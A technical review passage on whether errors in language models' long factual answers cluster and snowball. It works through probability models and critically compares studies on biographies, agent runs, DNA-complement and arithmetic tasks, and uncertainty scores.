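Claims can also depend mainly on the claim just before them, for example when one sentence gives both a place and a date. The simplest model is a stationary Markov chain, in which the probability of a claim depends only on the label of its immediate predecessor and every claim has the same marginal probability. With a mean of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours, a claim is true with probability 0.91 after a true claim and 0.81 after a false one. The all-true probability is

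0.9 × 0.91^9 = 0.385.

This is only slightly above 0.349. The correlation fades quickly, to 0.01 for claims two places apart and 0.001 for claims three places apart, and the next claim is no more likely to be true after a long run of true claims than after a single one. Raising the correlation between neighbours to 0.2 increases the probability to 0.42, well below the 0.573 for a shared cause with a correlation of 0.2 between all pairs. For 100 claims with the original correlation of 0.1, the probability that all are true is 0.00008. A researcher who measures only neighbouring claims could therefore find the same correlation in two sets of passages that contain very different numbers of error-free passages.

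### Snowballing

In snowballing, the order of the claims matters in a different way. Suppose a model makes an error with probability 0.05 at each claim until its first error, and with probability 0.30 at every claim after that. Without snowballing, the error rate would stay at 0.05 and ten claims would contain 0.5 errors on average. The probability that claim k is false is now

0.05 × 0.95^(k−1) + 0.30 × (1 − 0.95^(k−1)).

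The first term covers passages with no errors before claim k, and the second covers passages that already contain one. Summing both terms over ten claims gives 0.99 expected errors, almost double the number without snowballing.

Snowballing does not change the probability that all ten claims are true. The error rate rises to 0.30 only after a first error, so the probability of an error-free passage is 0.95^10 = 0.599 with or without snowballing. All the extra errors fall in passages that already had one. Snowballing raises the average number of errors in a failed passage from 1.2 to 2.5, and the probability of more than one error from 0.09 to 0.29.

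In this example, snowballing does not reduce the share of error-free passages. The marginal probabilities alone would suggest that it reduces that share by two-fifths, because they fall from 0.95 for the first claim to 0.86 for the tenth and their product is only 0.349.

This result depends on the clean-prefix probabilities staying fixed. They would fall, and error-free passages would become rarer, if later claims were harder for a reason other than snowballing, such as a biography moving from well-known facts to obscure ones. Snowballing alone adds errors to passages that already contain one, but it doesn't make error-free passages less common. A method that stops errors from spreading could therefore halve the number of false claims without reducing the number of passages that contain an error. To produce more error-free passages, it would have to prevent the first error or correct it afterward.

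Someone who knows only the marginal probabilities cannot tell the examples apart. In each, the expected share of correct claims is 0.90, and the product of the marginal probabilities is 0.349.

| Ten claims | All-true probability | Probability of more than one error | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each at 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.26 | 0.095 |
| Shared cause, correlation 0.2 | 0.573 | 0.24 | 0.159 |
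| Neighbours only, correlation 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.27 | 0.104 |
| Snowballing, error rate 0.05 then 0.30 | 0.599 | 0.29 | 0.148 |

The probability of more than one error varies much less than the probability that every claim is true. When the expected number of errors is held at about one, these forms of dependence mostly replace passages with a single error with a mixture of flawless passages and passages with many errors. The difference would matter to a hospital that needs flawless reports, but an editor who can correct only one claim might hardly notice it.

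### Can clustered errors make flawless passages rarer?

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) discuss industrial documents such as a bill of materials, where every item has to be right. As a rough guide to the chance of an error-free document, they use p^n, where p is the chance that each item is right and n is the number of items, with p = 0.9 and n = 10. They note that language models' errors are not independent, so the true probability can be lower than p^n when one wrong assumption makes many later items wrong, or higher when one correct step makes many later items right. They did not measure the correlations.

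By the chain rule, the all-true probability is below p^n exactly when the geometric mean of the clean-prefix probabilities is below p. Whether a cascade of errors lowers the all-true probability below p^n depends on how p is defined. If p is the average marginal probability, the snowballing example is a counterexample, since its all-true probability is 0.599 and p^n is 0.349. If p is the clean-prefix probability, the cascade has no effect and the all-true probability equals p^n.

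The statement does hold if p is the accuracy of an item when the model has started from the right assumption. Suppose a model misreads the request 20% of the time and then gets all ten items wrong. Otherwise, it gets each item right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability of a flawless document is then 0.8 × 0.9^10 = 0.279, which is lower than 0.9^10 = 0.349. This reading of p is plausible because Freeman and colleagues call it the "per-item base accuracy" and treat the misreading as an extra source of failure.

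An engineer who tested the model on single items with unambiguous instructions would measure this 0.9 and overestimate the number of flawless documents. In finished documents, however, only 72% of items would be right. An engineer who measured that accuracy and applied the product rule would get 0.72^10, or 0.037, and underestimate the number of flawless documents by a factor of seven.

The statement can hold with marginal probabilities, but only if the errors follow an unusual pattern. For example, 90 passages of ten claims each could include 18 with no errors, 70 with exactly one error at a random position, and 2 in which every claim is false. One claim in ten is false, as before. Errors are clustered in the sense that finding one false claim raises the probability that another given claim is false from 0.10 to 0.22. But only 20% of the passages are error-free, compared with the 35% expected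 if claims were independent.

The reason is that nearly every passage contains an error somewhere. If the first nine claims are true, the error is quite likely to be in the tenth, so the tenth is true with probability 0.72 instead of 0.9. Positive correlation between pairs of claims therefore doesn't guarantee that the product rule underestimates the chance of an error-free passage. That depends on how the probability of each claim changes when all the claims before it are true.

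### A formula for the gap

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They study agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions such as searching the web or running a program. An agent's steps correspond to the claims in a passage, and its complete run, which they call a trajectory, corresponds to the passage. Their results assume that one failed step makes the whole run fail. Real agents can often repair a mistake, but the assumption holds by definition for the all-true probability, because a passage with one false claim is not all true.

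They first show that calibrated scores for individual steps do not guarantee a calibrated score for the whole run. Suppose one fair coin flip decides whether each of an agent's two steps succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 for each is calibrated. The product of the scores is 0.25, but the agent completes both steps half the time. If a second agent's first step succeeds on heads and its second on tails, scores of 0.5 are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25. This agent never completes both steps, yet its step scores are identical to the first agent's.

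For two claims, the correlation ρ between their labels fills the gap exactly:

P(both true) = p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2)).

With both marginals at 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. For longer passages, Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues replaces marginal probabilities with clean-prefix probabilities one claim at a time and adds up the changes. If R is the all-true probability, then

R − p_1 p_2 … p_n = Σ_{k=2}^{n} (q_1 … q_{k−1}) (q_k − p_k) (p_{k+1} … p_n).

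The difference for each claim is

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1}).

Here R_{k−1} is the probability that the first k − 1 claims are all true, and ρ_k is the correlation between the label of claim k and an indicator that equals 1 if all earlier claims are true and 0 otherwise. The second formula follows from the definition of covariance, provided neither variable is constant.

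If every ρ_k is zero or positive, every term in the sum is too, and the product rule either underestimates the chance of an error-free passage or gets it exactly right. It can overestimate that chance only if some ρ_k is negative, as in the set of 90 passages where the tenth claim was less likely to be true when the other nine were true.

Weak dependence matters more in long passages because fewer of them stay free of errors, and those that do are a more select group. Suppose claim k has a marginal probability of 0.9 and ρ_k is 0.1. If half of all passages are still free of errors before claim k, the clean-prefix probability is 0.93. If only a tenth are, it is 0.99.

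Since the other factors in the sum are at most 1, the gap between R and the product cannot exceed the sum of the absolute differences |q_k − p_k|. This limit is loose. In the snowballing example, it is 0.49, while the actual gap is 0.25. For 20 steps with clean-prefix probabilities of 0.9, Lin and colleagues calculate that the limit exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

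Estimating q_k directly is difficult for a related reason, because only passages with no error before claim k count. Even if 80% of claims are true and the claims are independent, only one biography in 70 has no error before its twentieth claim. A researcher would need thousands of labelled biographies to estimate q_20 with any precision.

### Measured dependence between steps

Lin and colleagues measured the gap in two experiments. In the first, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, answered sets of four unrelated questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones. The questions came from GSM8K or TriviaQA, and each of the four conditions had 150 sets. No question depended on an earlier answer, so the shared conversation was the only obvious way for errors to become linked.

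The average correlation between errors was close to zero in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, mathematics problems in a shared conversation, it was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). The product of the marginals in that condition was 37.2%, but the model answered all four questions correctly in 42.0% of the sets. The direction fits Proposition 2, but one positive result out of four is weak evidence, and Lin and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests.

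The same condition shows that dependence can matter much less than overconfidence. Multiplying the model's stated confidences gave an average of 0.840, twice the actual success rate. Replacing the stated confidences with true marginal probabilities would lower this figure by 0.468, and accounting for dependence would then raise it by 0.048. A product of claim scores that is far too high is therefore a sign of inflated scores, since positive dependence makes the product too low, not too high.

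The second experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps each across 134 games. A planning program supplied the shortest remaining route to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not make that route longer.

| Steps | Product of marginals | Actual share of runs without an error | Largest gap allowed by the formula |
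|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.757 |

At 50 steps, the product rule predicted about half as many error-free runs as actually occurred. The difference per step is small. Over 20 steps, the predicted share of error-free runs corresponds to a typical success rate of 96.5% per step, and the actual share to 97.7%.

Some of this dependence arises because some games are harder than others. Each game was played about four times, so Lin and colleagues could compare runs of the same game. The correlation between a step being correct and all the steps before it being correct was 0.079 across all runs and 0.035 within games (95% interval 0.002 to 0.067). They attribute the within-game correlation to errors that spread. This is plausible, because later steps start from the state that earlier ones left, but the correlation doesn't establish the cause. A run that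 reached a difficult part of the house by chance would also have several errors in a row.

The correlation depends on what counts as an error. When a step had to make progress towards the goal to count as correct, the correlation within games rose from 0.035 to 0.395. For Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, it rose from 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.265. Factual claims need their own measurements, and the choice of label could matter there too. A checker that marks a claim as unsupported whenever it rests on a false one will find more dependence than a checker that judges each claim alone.

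## Do early errors cause later ones?

Errors in long answers tend to cluster, and they often become more frequent towards the end. Snowballing would produce both patterns, but there are other explanations. A shared cause, such as an obscure subject, could account for the clustering. A model may also lose accuracy as the preceding text grows, whether or not that text is true (the long-context explanation). Or it may start with well-known facts and, when those run out, fill the remaining space with less certain details.

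Finished text rarely separates these explanations, but they predict different results when a researcher changes something.

| Explanation | Do errors become more frequent along the passage? | Does correcting an early error improve later claims? | Does moving to a fresh topic help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowballing | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Shared cause | No | No | No |
| Long context | Yes | No | No |
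| Running out of facts | Yes | No | Yes |

If snowballing is the main cause of later errors, correcting the first few sentences would protect the rest of a passage. If later errors occur mainly because the model runs out of facts, asking for a shorter passage would work better. Snowballing does not affect the number of error-free passages.

### Wrong answers and their justifications

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested since-replaced versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, each question asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. In the second, each question asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer was always no. In the third, each question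 listed 12 flights between 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, and the correct answer was again always no.

Any justification for a wrong answer to these questions must be false. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and then claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. The questions take several steps to work out, but both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, so the first word was often little better than a guess. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 16.6%.

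Zhang's team then asked each model about its false justifications in a new conversation, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. Having already given an answer apparently led the models to make claims that they could have rejected. These percentages may be too high, because the correct reply to every question about a false justification is "no". A model that tended to answer "no" would score well even if it could not tell true justifications from false ones. Similar questions with the answer "yes" would have measured this tendency.

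The design also makes the second error unavoidable, because once a model has written that a prime number is not prime, any factors it gives must be wrong. Few claims in a biography have to justify an earlier one in this way, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often errors spread in ordinary factual text.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. The models answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time. Choosing tokens more randomly had little effect.

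Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which compares how models treat the same error in a user's message and in their own output. Its "blind spot" rate measures how often a model fails to correct an error in its own output that it can correct in a user's message. The rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, and 52.5% for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across fourteen open models it averaged 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently find many of these errors but did not check for them without the added word. However, the benchmark measures failures to correct an error, and a model can leave an error uncorrected without making another.

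*PHRBench* (2026) measures whether false text leads to wrong answers, but puts the falsehood in the prompt. It pairs 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming with background information that is either accurate or contains one false element. The false element lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average across 18 models, and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2, from 61.6% to 44.7%. GPT-5.2's responses averaged about 45 tokens, so it wrote out little reasoning that might have exposed the falsehood.

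Larger models in the same family often lost more points in *PHRBench*, but they also had more correct answers to lose. The drop for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, grew from 4.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.0 at 72 billion, but each of these two models lost about 15–16% of the answers it would otherwise have got right. In the newer Qwen3 family, that share grew from 5% at 8 billion parameters to 19% at 235 billion. A model may have good reason to accept what a user tells it, so these figures do not show how readily it would accept its own errors.

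### Longer biographies by GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues compared snowballing, long context and running out of facts as explanations for errors in ordinary factual text. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. The share of true claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects that were not people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

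Most of this decline seems to happen early. If a 500-word biography consists of the 100-word version plus extra text, with claims spread evenly over the words, the second hundred words would be about 90% accurate and the last three hundred about 89%. An unusually accurate opening followed by a nearly constant error rate would explain the falling average, so errors that keep accumulating could account for little of it.

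To look for snowballing, the researchers gave each false claim the value 1 and each true claim the value 0, then calculated the autocorrelation of each biography:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)².

Here x_t is the value of claim t, x̄ is the average for that biography, and k is the distance between the two claims. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but in the earlier Markov chain, the same correlation made errors about twice as common after a false claim as after a true one.

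Because the formula subtracts each biography's average, it cannot detect a shared cause that affects the whole biography equally. In the earlier set of passages, where errors are concentrated with five in each faulty passage, any two claims in the same passage have a correlation of 0.38. But if the errors are in random order, the expected autocorrelation in the faulty passages is −0.1. In the other passages it is undefined because both sums are zero. An autocorrelation near zero is therefore evidence against errors that spread over long distances within a passage, but not against dependence in general.

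The researchers also changed the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from it. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Share of true claims | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

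The false opening had almost no effect on the later claims. Each version had about 11,000 of them, so the test would probably have detected a drop of several points, but not one of half a point.

A wrong date of birth is a mild test, because few later claims depend on it. In the Orrell biography, changing 1871 to 1881 might lead the model to write that Orrell lived into her sixties, but it has no bearing on which university she attended. Changing her occupation from botanist to painter would affect nearly everything that follows. The alterations also left most of the first sentence intact, since its share of true claims fell by only 14 points. The experiment is good evidence that errors in small details do little harm in GPT-4o's biographies, but it doesn't show what happens after an error about who the person was.

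In the test of the long-context explanation, GPT-4o wrote a section on the person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from about 100 words to 400–450 barely changed the accuracy of the career section, which stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%. This is also evidence against snowballing from one section to the next, because the longer first sections must have contained more errors.

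The last test compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two. Both versions covered the same topics overall, but the divided texts were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. For early life and personal life, for example, the share of true claims rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main reason accuracy falls with length.

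That is the best explanation of their results, although the comparison of topics does not by itself rule out snowballing. If errors spread mainly within a topic, dividing the text would also stop them from spreading. The results from altering the first sentences make this less likely, but only for errors of detail. All these results come from one model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Do larger models snowball more?

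Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, concludes nearly the opposite, that a model's own errors cause more errors and that the effect grows with model size. The study covers eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all without a separate thinking phase. The models answered biography prompts, questions on many topics from the LongFact++ collection, and questions about subjects from real conversations with chatbots. For the first two sets, Claude split each answer into claims and checked them by searching the web.

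Claims near the end of an answer were false more often than claims near the beginning in almost every combination of model and prompts. Chakrabarti reports this increase relative to the error rate at the start, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% increase. This relative increase is up to 39 times as large in the biggest models as in the smallest ones with a clear effect. But the same rise in percentage points produces a larger relative increase when the starting error rate is lower. Multiplying the relative increase by the starting error rate gives the rise in percentage points, shown here for Qwen3 on LongFact++.

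| Parameters | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Rise in points | Error rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 8.8 | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 18.6 | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 22.9 | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 20.5 | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 15.4 | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 17.0 | 28% |

Above 1.7 billion parameters, the percentage-point rise in the share of false claims shows no upward trend. The larger models are also more accurate at both the start and the end of an answer, so calling them less reliable is misleading. A simpler straight-line fit to the biographies gives similar results, with rises of 2.7, 7.1, 24.3, 17.7, 15.2 and 22.3 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. The smallest models have little room to get worse. On biographies, the 0.6-billion-parameter model starts with 97% of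 its claims false, so that share cannot rise by more than three points.

The pattern is less clear on the questions from real conversations, where the rise was 37 points for the 8-billion model, 17 for the 14-billion model and 40 for the 32-billion model. Larger models may lose more accuracy over the course of an answer on some kinds of question, but the loss does not increase steadily with model size, and the increase is far smaller than 39-fold.

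Snowballing, long context and running out of facts would each make accuracy decline along the answer, so the decline alone does not show which is the cause. Chakrabarti argues against lack of knowledge as the explanation by comparing subjects that have a Wikipedia page with those that don't. The decline was statistically significant for ten of the eleven models on subjects with a page, but for only six on the others. Running out of facts explains this at least as well, because a model that knows nothing about a subject has no reliable facts to use first, so its accuracy has little room to fall.

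Chakrabarti looks for snowballing more directly by comparing the error rate of claims that follow a false claim with that of claims that follow a true one. The ratio of the first rate to the second is the relative risk. The main comparison uses only mixed passages, which contain at least one true and one false claim, to reduce the influence of hard topics.

| Qwen3 parameters | Error rate after a true claim | Error rate after a false claim | Difference in points | Relative risk |
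|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises with every increase in model size, but the difference in percentage points is constant from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The relative risk keeps rising because the larger models make fewer errors after a true claim.

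The difference in error rates is also roughly the correlation between neighbouring claims, so the correlation is about 0.2 here and 0.1 in GPT-4o's biographies. These measurements differ only by a factor of two, although one study calls its correlation weak and the other describes a dominant form of failure. The GPT-4o correlation is lower but corresponds to a higher relative risk, about 2.1 if 10% of claims are false.

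Hard topics still affect the comparison when it is restricted to mixed passages. A mixed passage of ten claims can contain one error or nine, and a false claim is more likely to come from a passage with nine. Chakrabarti's statistical model estimates how much accuracy varies between passages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which is right 65% of the time on average, the estimate implies that about one passage in six is more than 88% accurate and about one in six is less than 40% accurate.

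This spread can produce a relative risk above 1 without any snowballing. Suppose that each passage has eight claims, about as many as in the 256-token answers that Chakrabarti uses elsewhere, and that the claims are independent once the passage's accuracy is fixed. In mixed passages, the error rate would then be about 46% after a false claim and 36% after a true one, a relative risk of about 1.3. A shared cause could therefore account for roughly half of the observed 21-point difference, and for more if the passages were longer, because fewer would be entirely true or entirely false and drop out of the comparison.

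When all passages are included, not just mixed ones, the observed difference for the 8-billion-parameter model is 42 points. By the same calculation, variation between passages would produce only half of that. The rest could come from snowballing, from neighbouring claims that share a sentence and concern the same obscure detail, or from the tendency of errors to occur near the end of a passage, where their neighbours are also more likely to be false.

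### An experiment guided by a stronger model

Chakrabarti therefore also intervened in the writing. A stronger model from the same family ran alongside the smaller one and calculated its own probability for each possible next token. For a token x, let

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the smaller model's probability and p_O the stronger model's. A positive δ means that the smaller model finds the token more likely than the stronger one does. Let μ be the mean of δ over the tokens that the smaller model might write. The intervention replaces p_M with

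q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)).

The first term in the exponent lowers the probability of tokens on which the models disagree unusually strongly in either direction. The second keeps the mean of δ at μ. The variance of δ shrinks, to half its original value at the most successful setting. The change applies only near points where the stronger model strongly prefers a token that the smaller model gives too little probability, and it affected 16 to 48 tokens per answer on average.

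The error rate in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%, and for Qwen3-14B from 21.9% to 8.8%. The number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models did not improve simply by saying less. These are best-case figures because Chakrabarti picked the timing and strength that worked best for each model after seeing the results. Four of the six models also had only 20 to 23 answers each.

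Chakrabarti argues that the method does not work by importing the stronger model's knowledge, because the mean disagreement between the models stays the same. The formula does not simply copy the stronger model's answer. Suppose the smaller model assigns three possible birth years a probability of one third each, and the stronger model assigns them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the variance changes the smaller model's probabilities to about 0.11, 0.69 and 0.20, so the year with the highest probability under the stronger model becomes less likely.

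But the second year gains only because of the probabilities that the stronger model gave to all three years. A different stronger model could favour another year, even with the same mean disagreement. The stronger model also affects when the intervention happens, which is when the smaller model gives a low probability to something that the stronger one gives a high probability. Keeping the mean fixed limits how much information can pass between the models, but some still can.

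One comparison supports Chakrabarti's reading. For the three Qwen3 models and OLMo-3-7B, increasing the variance at the same kind of moment did not reduce errors, so the timing alone cannot explain the improvement. But both versions use the stronger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to make more likely. A better control would base the formula on a model with no more knowledge than the smaller one. Another would have the stronger model write the same few dozen tokens, to measure how much its knowledge alone can reduce errors.

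With the intervention, Qwen3-8B's error rate is surprisingly low at 12.8%, about half that of Qwen3-32B, the stronger model here, on LongFact++ as a whole. Either the intervention does more than pass on knowledge, or the small selection of prompts and the choice of the best setting make the result look better than it is.

Even without any transfer of knowledge, the experiment would not be a clean test of snowballing, because the stronger model keeps helping through the rest of the answer and can prevent each later error separately. To test whether the first error causes the later ones, researchers would correct that error and then let the smaller model continue alone.

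A second version of the experiment comes closer to this. Chakrabarti selected answers with two false claims in a row and applied the formula only to the tokens between them. The second claim was then true in 21% to 60% of cases. But the sample included only answers whose second claim was false, so the error rate before the intervention was 100%. Any change that made the model write that claim again would have produced some true ones.

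In the earlier figures for mixed passages, Qwen3-8B's next claim after a false one is false 50% of the time, so rewriting it without the intervention might produce a true claim in about half of cases. With the intervention, the rewritten claim was true in 33% to 39% of cases. The 4-billion model did better with the intervention than the estimate for a fresh attempt (50% to 52%, against 40%), and the 1.7-billion model did worse (21% to 28%, against 32%). The selected prompts were probably harder than average, which would make these comparisons understate the intervention's effect, but the experiment needed a control group in which the model simply wrote its answers again.

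### Changing the earlier text

Amit and colleagues changed the earlier text without using another model. In the task they used from their benchmark, SALT, a model reads a long sequence of DNA letters and writes the partner of each one, swapping A with T and C with G. Each correct answer depends only on the input, so one wrong letter is no reason to write another.

The researchers took sequences that the models had written, made some correct letters wrong or some wrong letters correct, and had the model rewrite a later letter. The experiment covered 4,910 positions and about 46,000 altered versions. Making earlier letters wrong lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting them raised it by 12. Over the full range, a ten-point increase in the share of correct earlier letters raised that chance by about four points.

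This is clear evidence of causal influence, since the alterations were the only difference between the versions. Both distant and recent letters mattered. The share of correct letters in the whole earlier text had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters, when each was adjusted for the other. But the whole text contains many more letters, so each one changes the share less. In a text of 100 letters, a single recent letter has roughly six times the effect of an earlier one. Recent letters may matter more because models use them to keep their place in the input, which they don't need to do when writing a biography.

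Even when all the earlier letters were correct, the estimated chance of a correct next letter fell with length, from 92% at the beginning to 23% or less in the longest sequences. Nearly all of the average decline happened within the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues describe this as a limited background effect, but it is larger than the average effect of making earlier letters wrong. The effect of length is also less certain, because they did not vary length experimentally and long sequences without errors are probably rare.

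Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the same kind of influence in simple arithmetic. Their prompt listed words, each with a number. In every turn of a long conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns incorrect.

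Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model became. Large open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the conversation does not explain why they did worse when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its answers did not eliminate it.

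Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer were not affected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, so they may have avoided the effect by not using those answers.

### Where the studies conflict

Differences in what each study changed explain some of the disagreement. In the questions about primes, the model cannot write a true justification for a wrong answer. In the DNA and arithmetic tasks, errors could make up a large part of the earlier text, and a model that imitates its earlier mistakes will make more. The altered biographies usually contained one or two wrong details among about sixty claims, and few of the other claims depended on them. An early error can therefore cause later ones in some tasks and have almost no effect in others.

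The amount of error explains only part of the difference. By the time GPT-4o wrote its second sentence, the share of true claims before it had fallen by 14 points. If biographies were as sensitive to earlier errors as the DNA task, the second sentence's accuracy would have fallen by about six points, but it fell by only half a point. Biographies seem more robust, perhaps because a model recalls each fact about a person more or less separately.

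The studies also seem to disagree about reasoning. In all the models Amit and colleagues tested, including reasoning models, accuracy was much lower after many earlier errors than after few. They conclude that reasoning models are no more resilient, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removed the effect. Amit and colleagues analyzed finished answers, in which a difficult problem would cause errors throughout even if no error caused another. Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment, so their result is stronger evidence about causes.

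It may not apply to biographies, though. The models in the arithmetic task could think again before every turn, but a model that writes a biography usually thinks once and then produces the whole text, as in the SALT tasks. An experiment that altered the early text of a reasoning model's final answer would show whether thinking beforehand gives any protection.

Zhao and colleagues and Chakrabarti still disagree about why long factual answers become less accurate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model running out of reliable facts, while Chakrabarti attributes it to the model's own earlier errors. Both studied biographies and measured similar amounts of clustering, so their data disagree less than their conclusions. For errors of detail in GPT-4o's biographies, the evidence favours running out of facts, because changing the early text made no measurable difference and changing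 the topic did. Chakrabarti's smaller models may behave differently, but that study never corrected an early error and then let the model continue unaided. Neither study tested an error about a central fact, such as the person's profession, where snowballing would be most likely.

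## Claim scores that depend on earlier text

Even if early errors cause few later ones, they can make the later ones hard to detect. Claim 8 in the Orrell biography, that the moss she discovered is named after her, is false if she never discovered a moss. But when the model writes claim 8, its input includes the earlier claim that she discovered one, and naming the moss after her fits that input well. The tokens of claim 8 can therefore have high probabilities even though the claim is false.

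Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, show this in an answer by Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Asked which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States, Gemma wrongly began its answer with "Spanish". It gave that token a low probability but every later token a high one, so the answer as a whole looked confident.

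### From a conditional to a marginal probability

Let z_2 be the label of a claim and z_1 the label of the claim before it. The law of total probability splits the marginal probability of the later claim into two cases:

P(z_2 = 1) = P(z_2 = 1 | z_1 = 1) P(z_1 = 1) + P(z_2 = 1 | z_1 = 0) P(z_1 = 0).

Suppose the biography also says that Orrell taught at a school in Cardiff, and then that she lived in Cardiff during those years. The second claim has probability 0.95 if she taught there and 0.20 if she didn't, since she might have lived in Cardiff anyway. If the probability that she taught there is 0.60, the marginal probability of the second claim is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.65.

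The correction depends on how doubtful the first claim is and on how often the second is true without it.

| Probability of the first claim | Second claim never true without the first | Second claim true 20% of the time without the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.570 | 0.650 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.425 |

The expected share of true claims among the two is the average of their marginal probabilities, (0.60 + 0.65)/2 = 0.625. The probability that both are true is the first claim's marginal probability times the second's conditional probability, 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Averaging 0.60 and 0.95 gives 0.775, which is too high for the expected share. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.65 gives 0.39, which is too low for the probability that both are true.

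The 0.95 in this example is conditional on the sentence about the school being true, whereas a token probability is conditional only on that sentence being in the model's input. Vazhentsev and colleagues assume that the model treats everything it has written as correct, which would make its token probabilities resemble probabilities given that the earlier sentence is true. If the model has some internal sign that the earlier sentence is doubtful, its later token probabilities may already partly reflect that doubt, and the formula would then count it twice.

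### Do later errors look more certain?

Chakrabarti tested whether semantic entropy, a common uncertainty score, drops after the first error. To compute it, a program has a model answer several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. The score is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. Chakrabarti compared the score of the first false claim in a run of false claims with the scores of the false claims that directly followed it.

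| Qwen3 parameters | Semantic entropy of first false claims | Semantic entropy of follow-on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the follow-on claims than for the first errors. The follow-on claims also outnumbered the first errors by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858), so a detector that worked well only on first errors would miss most of the false claims.

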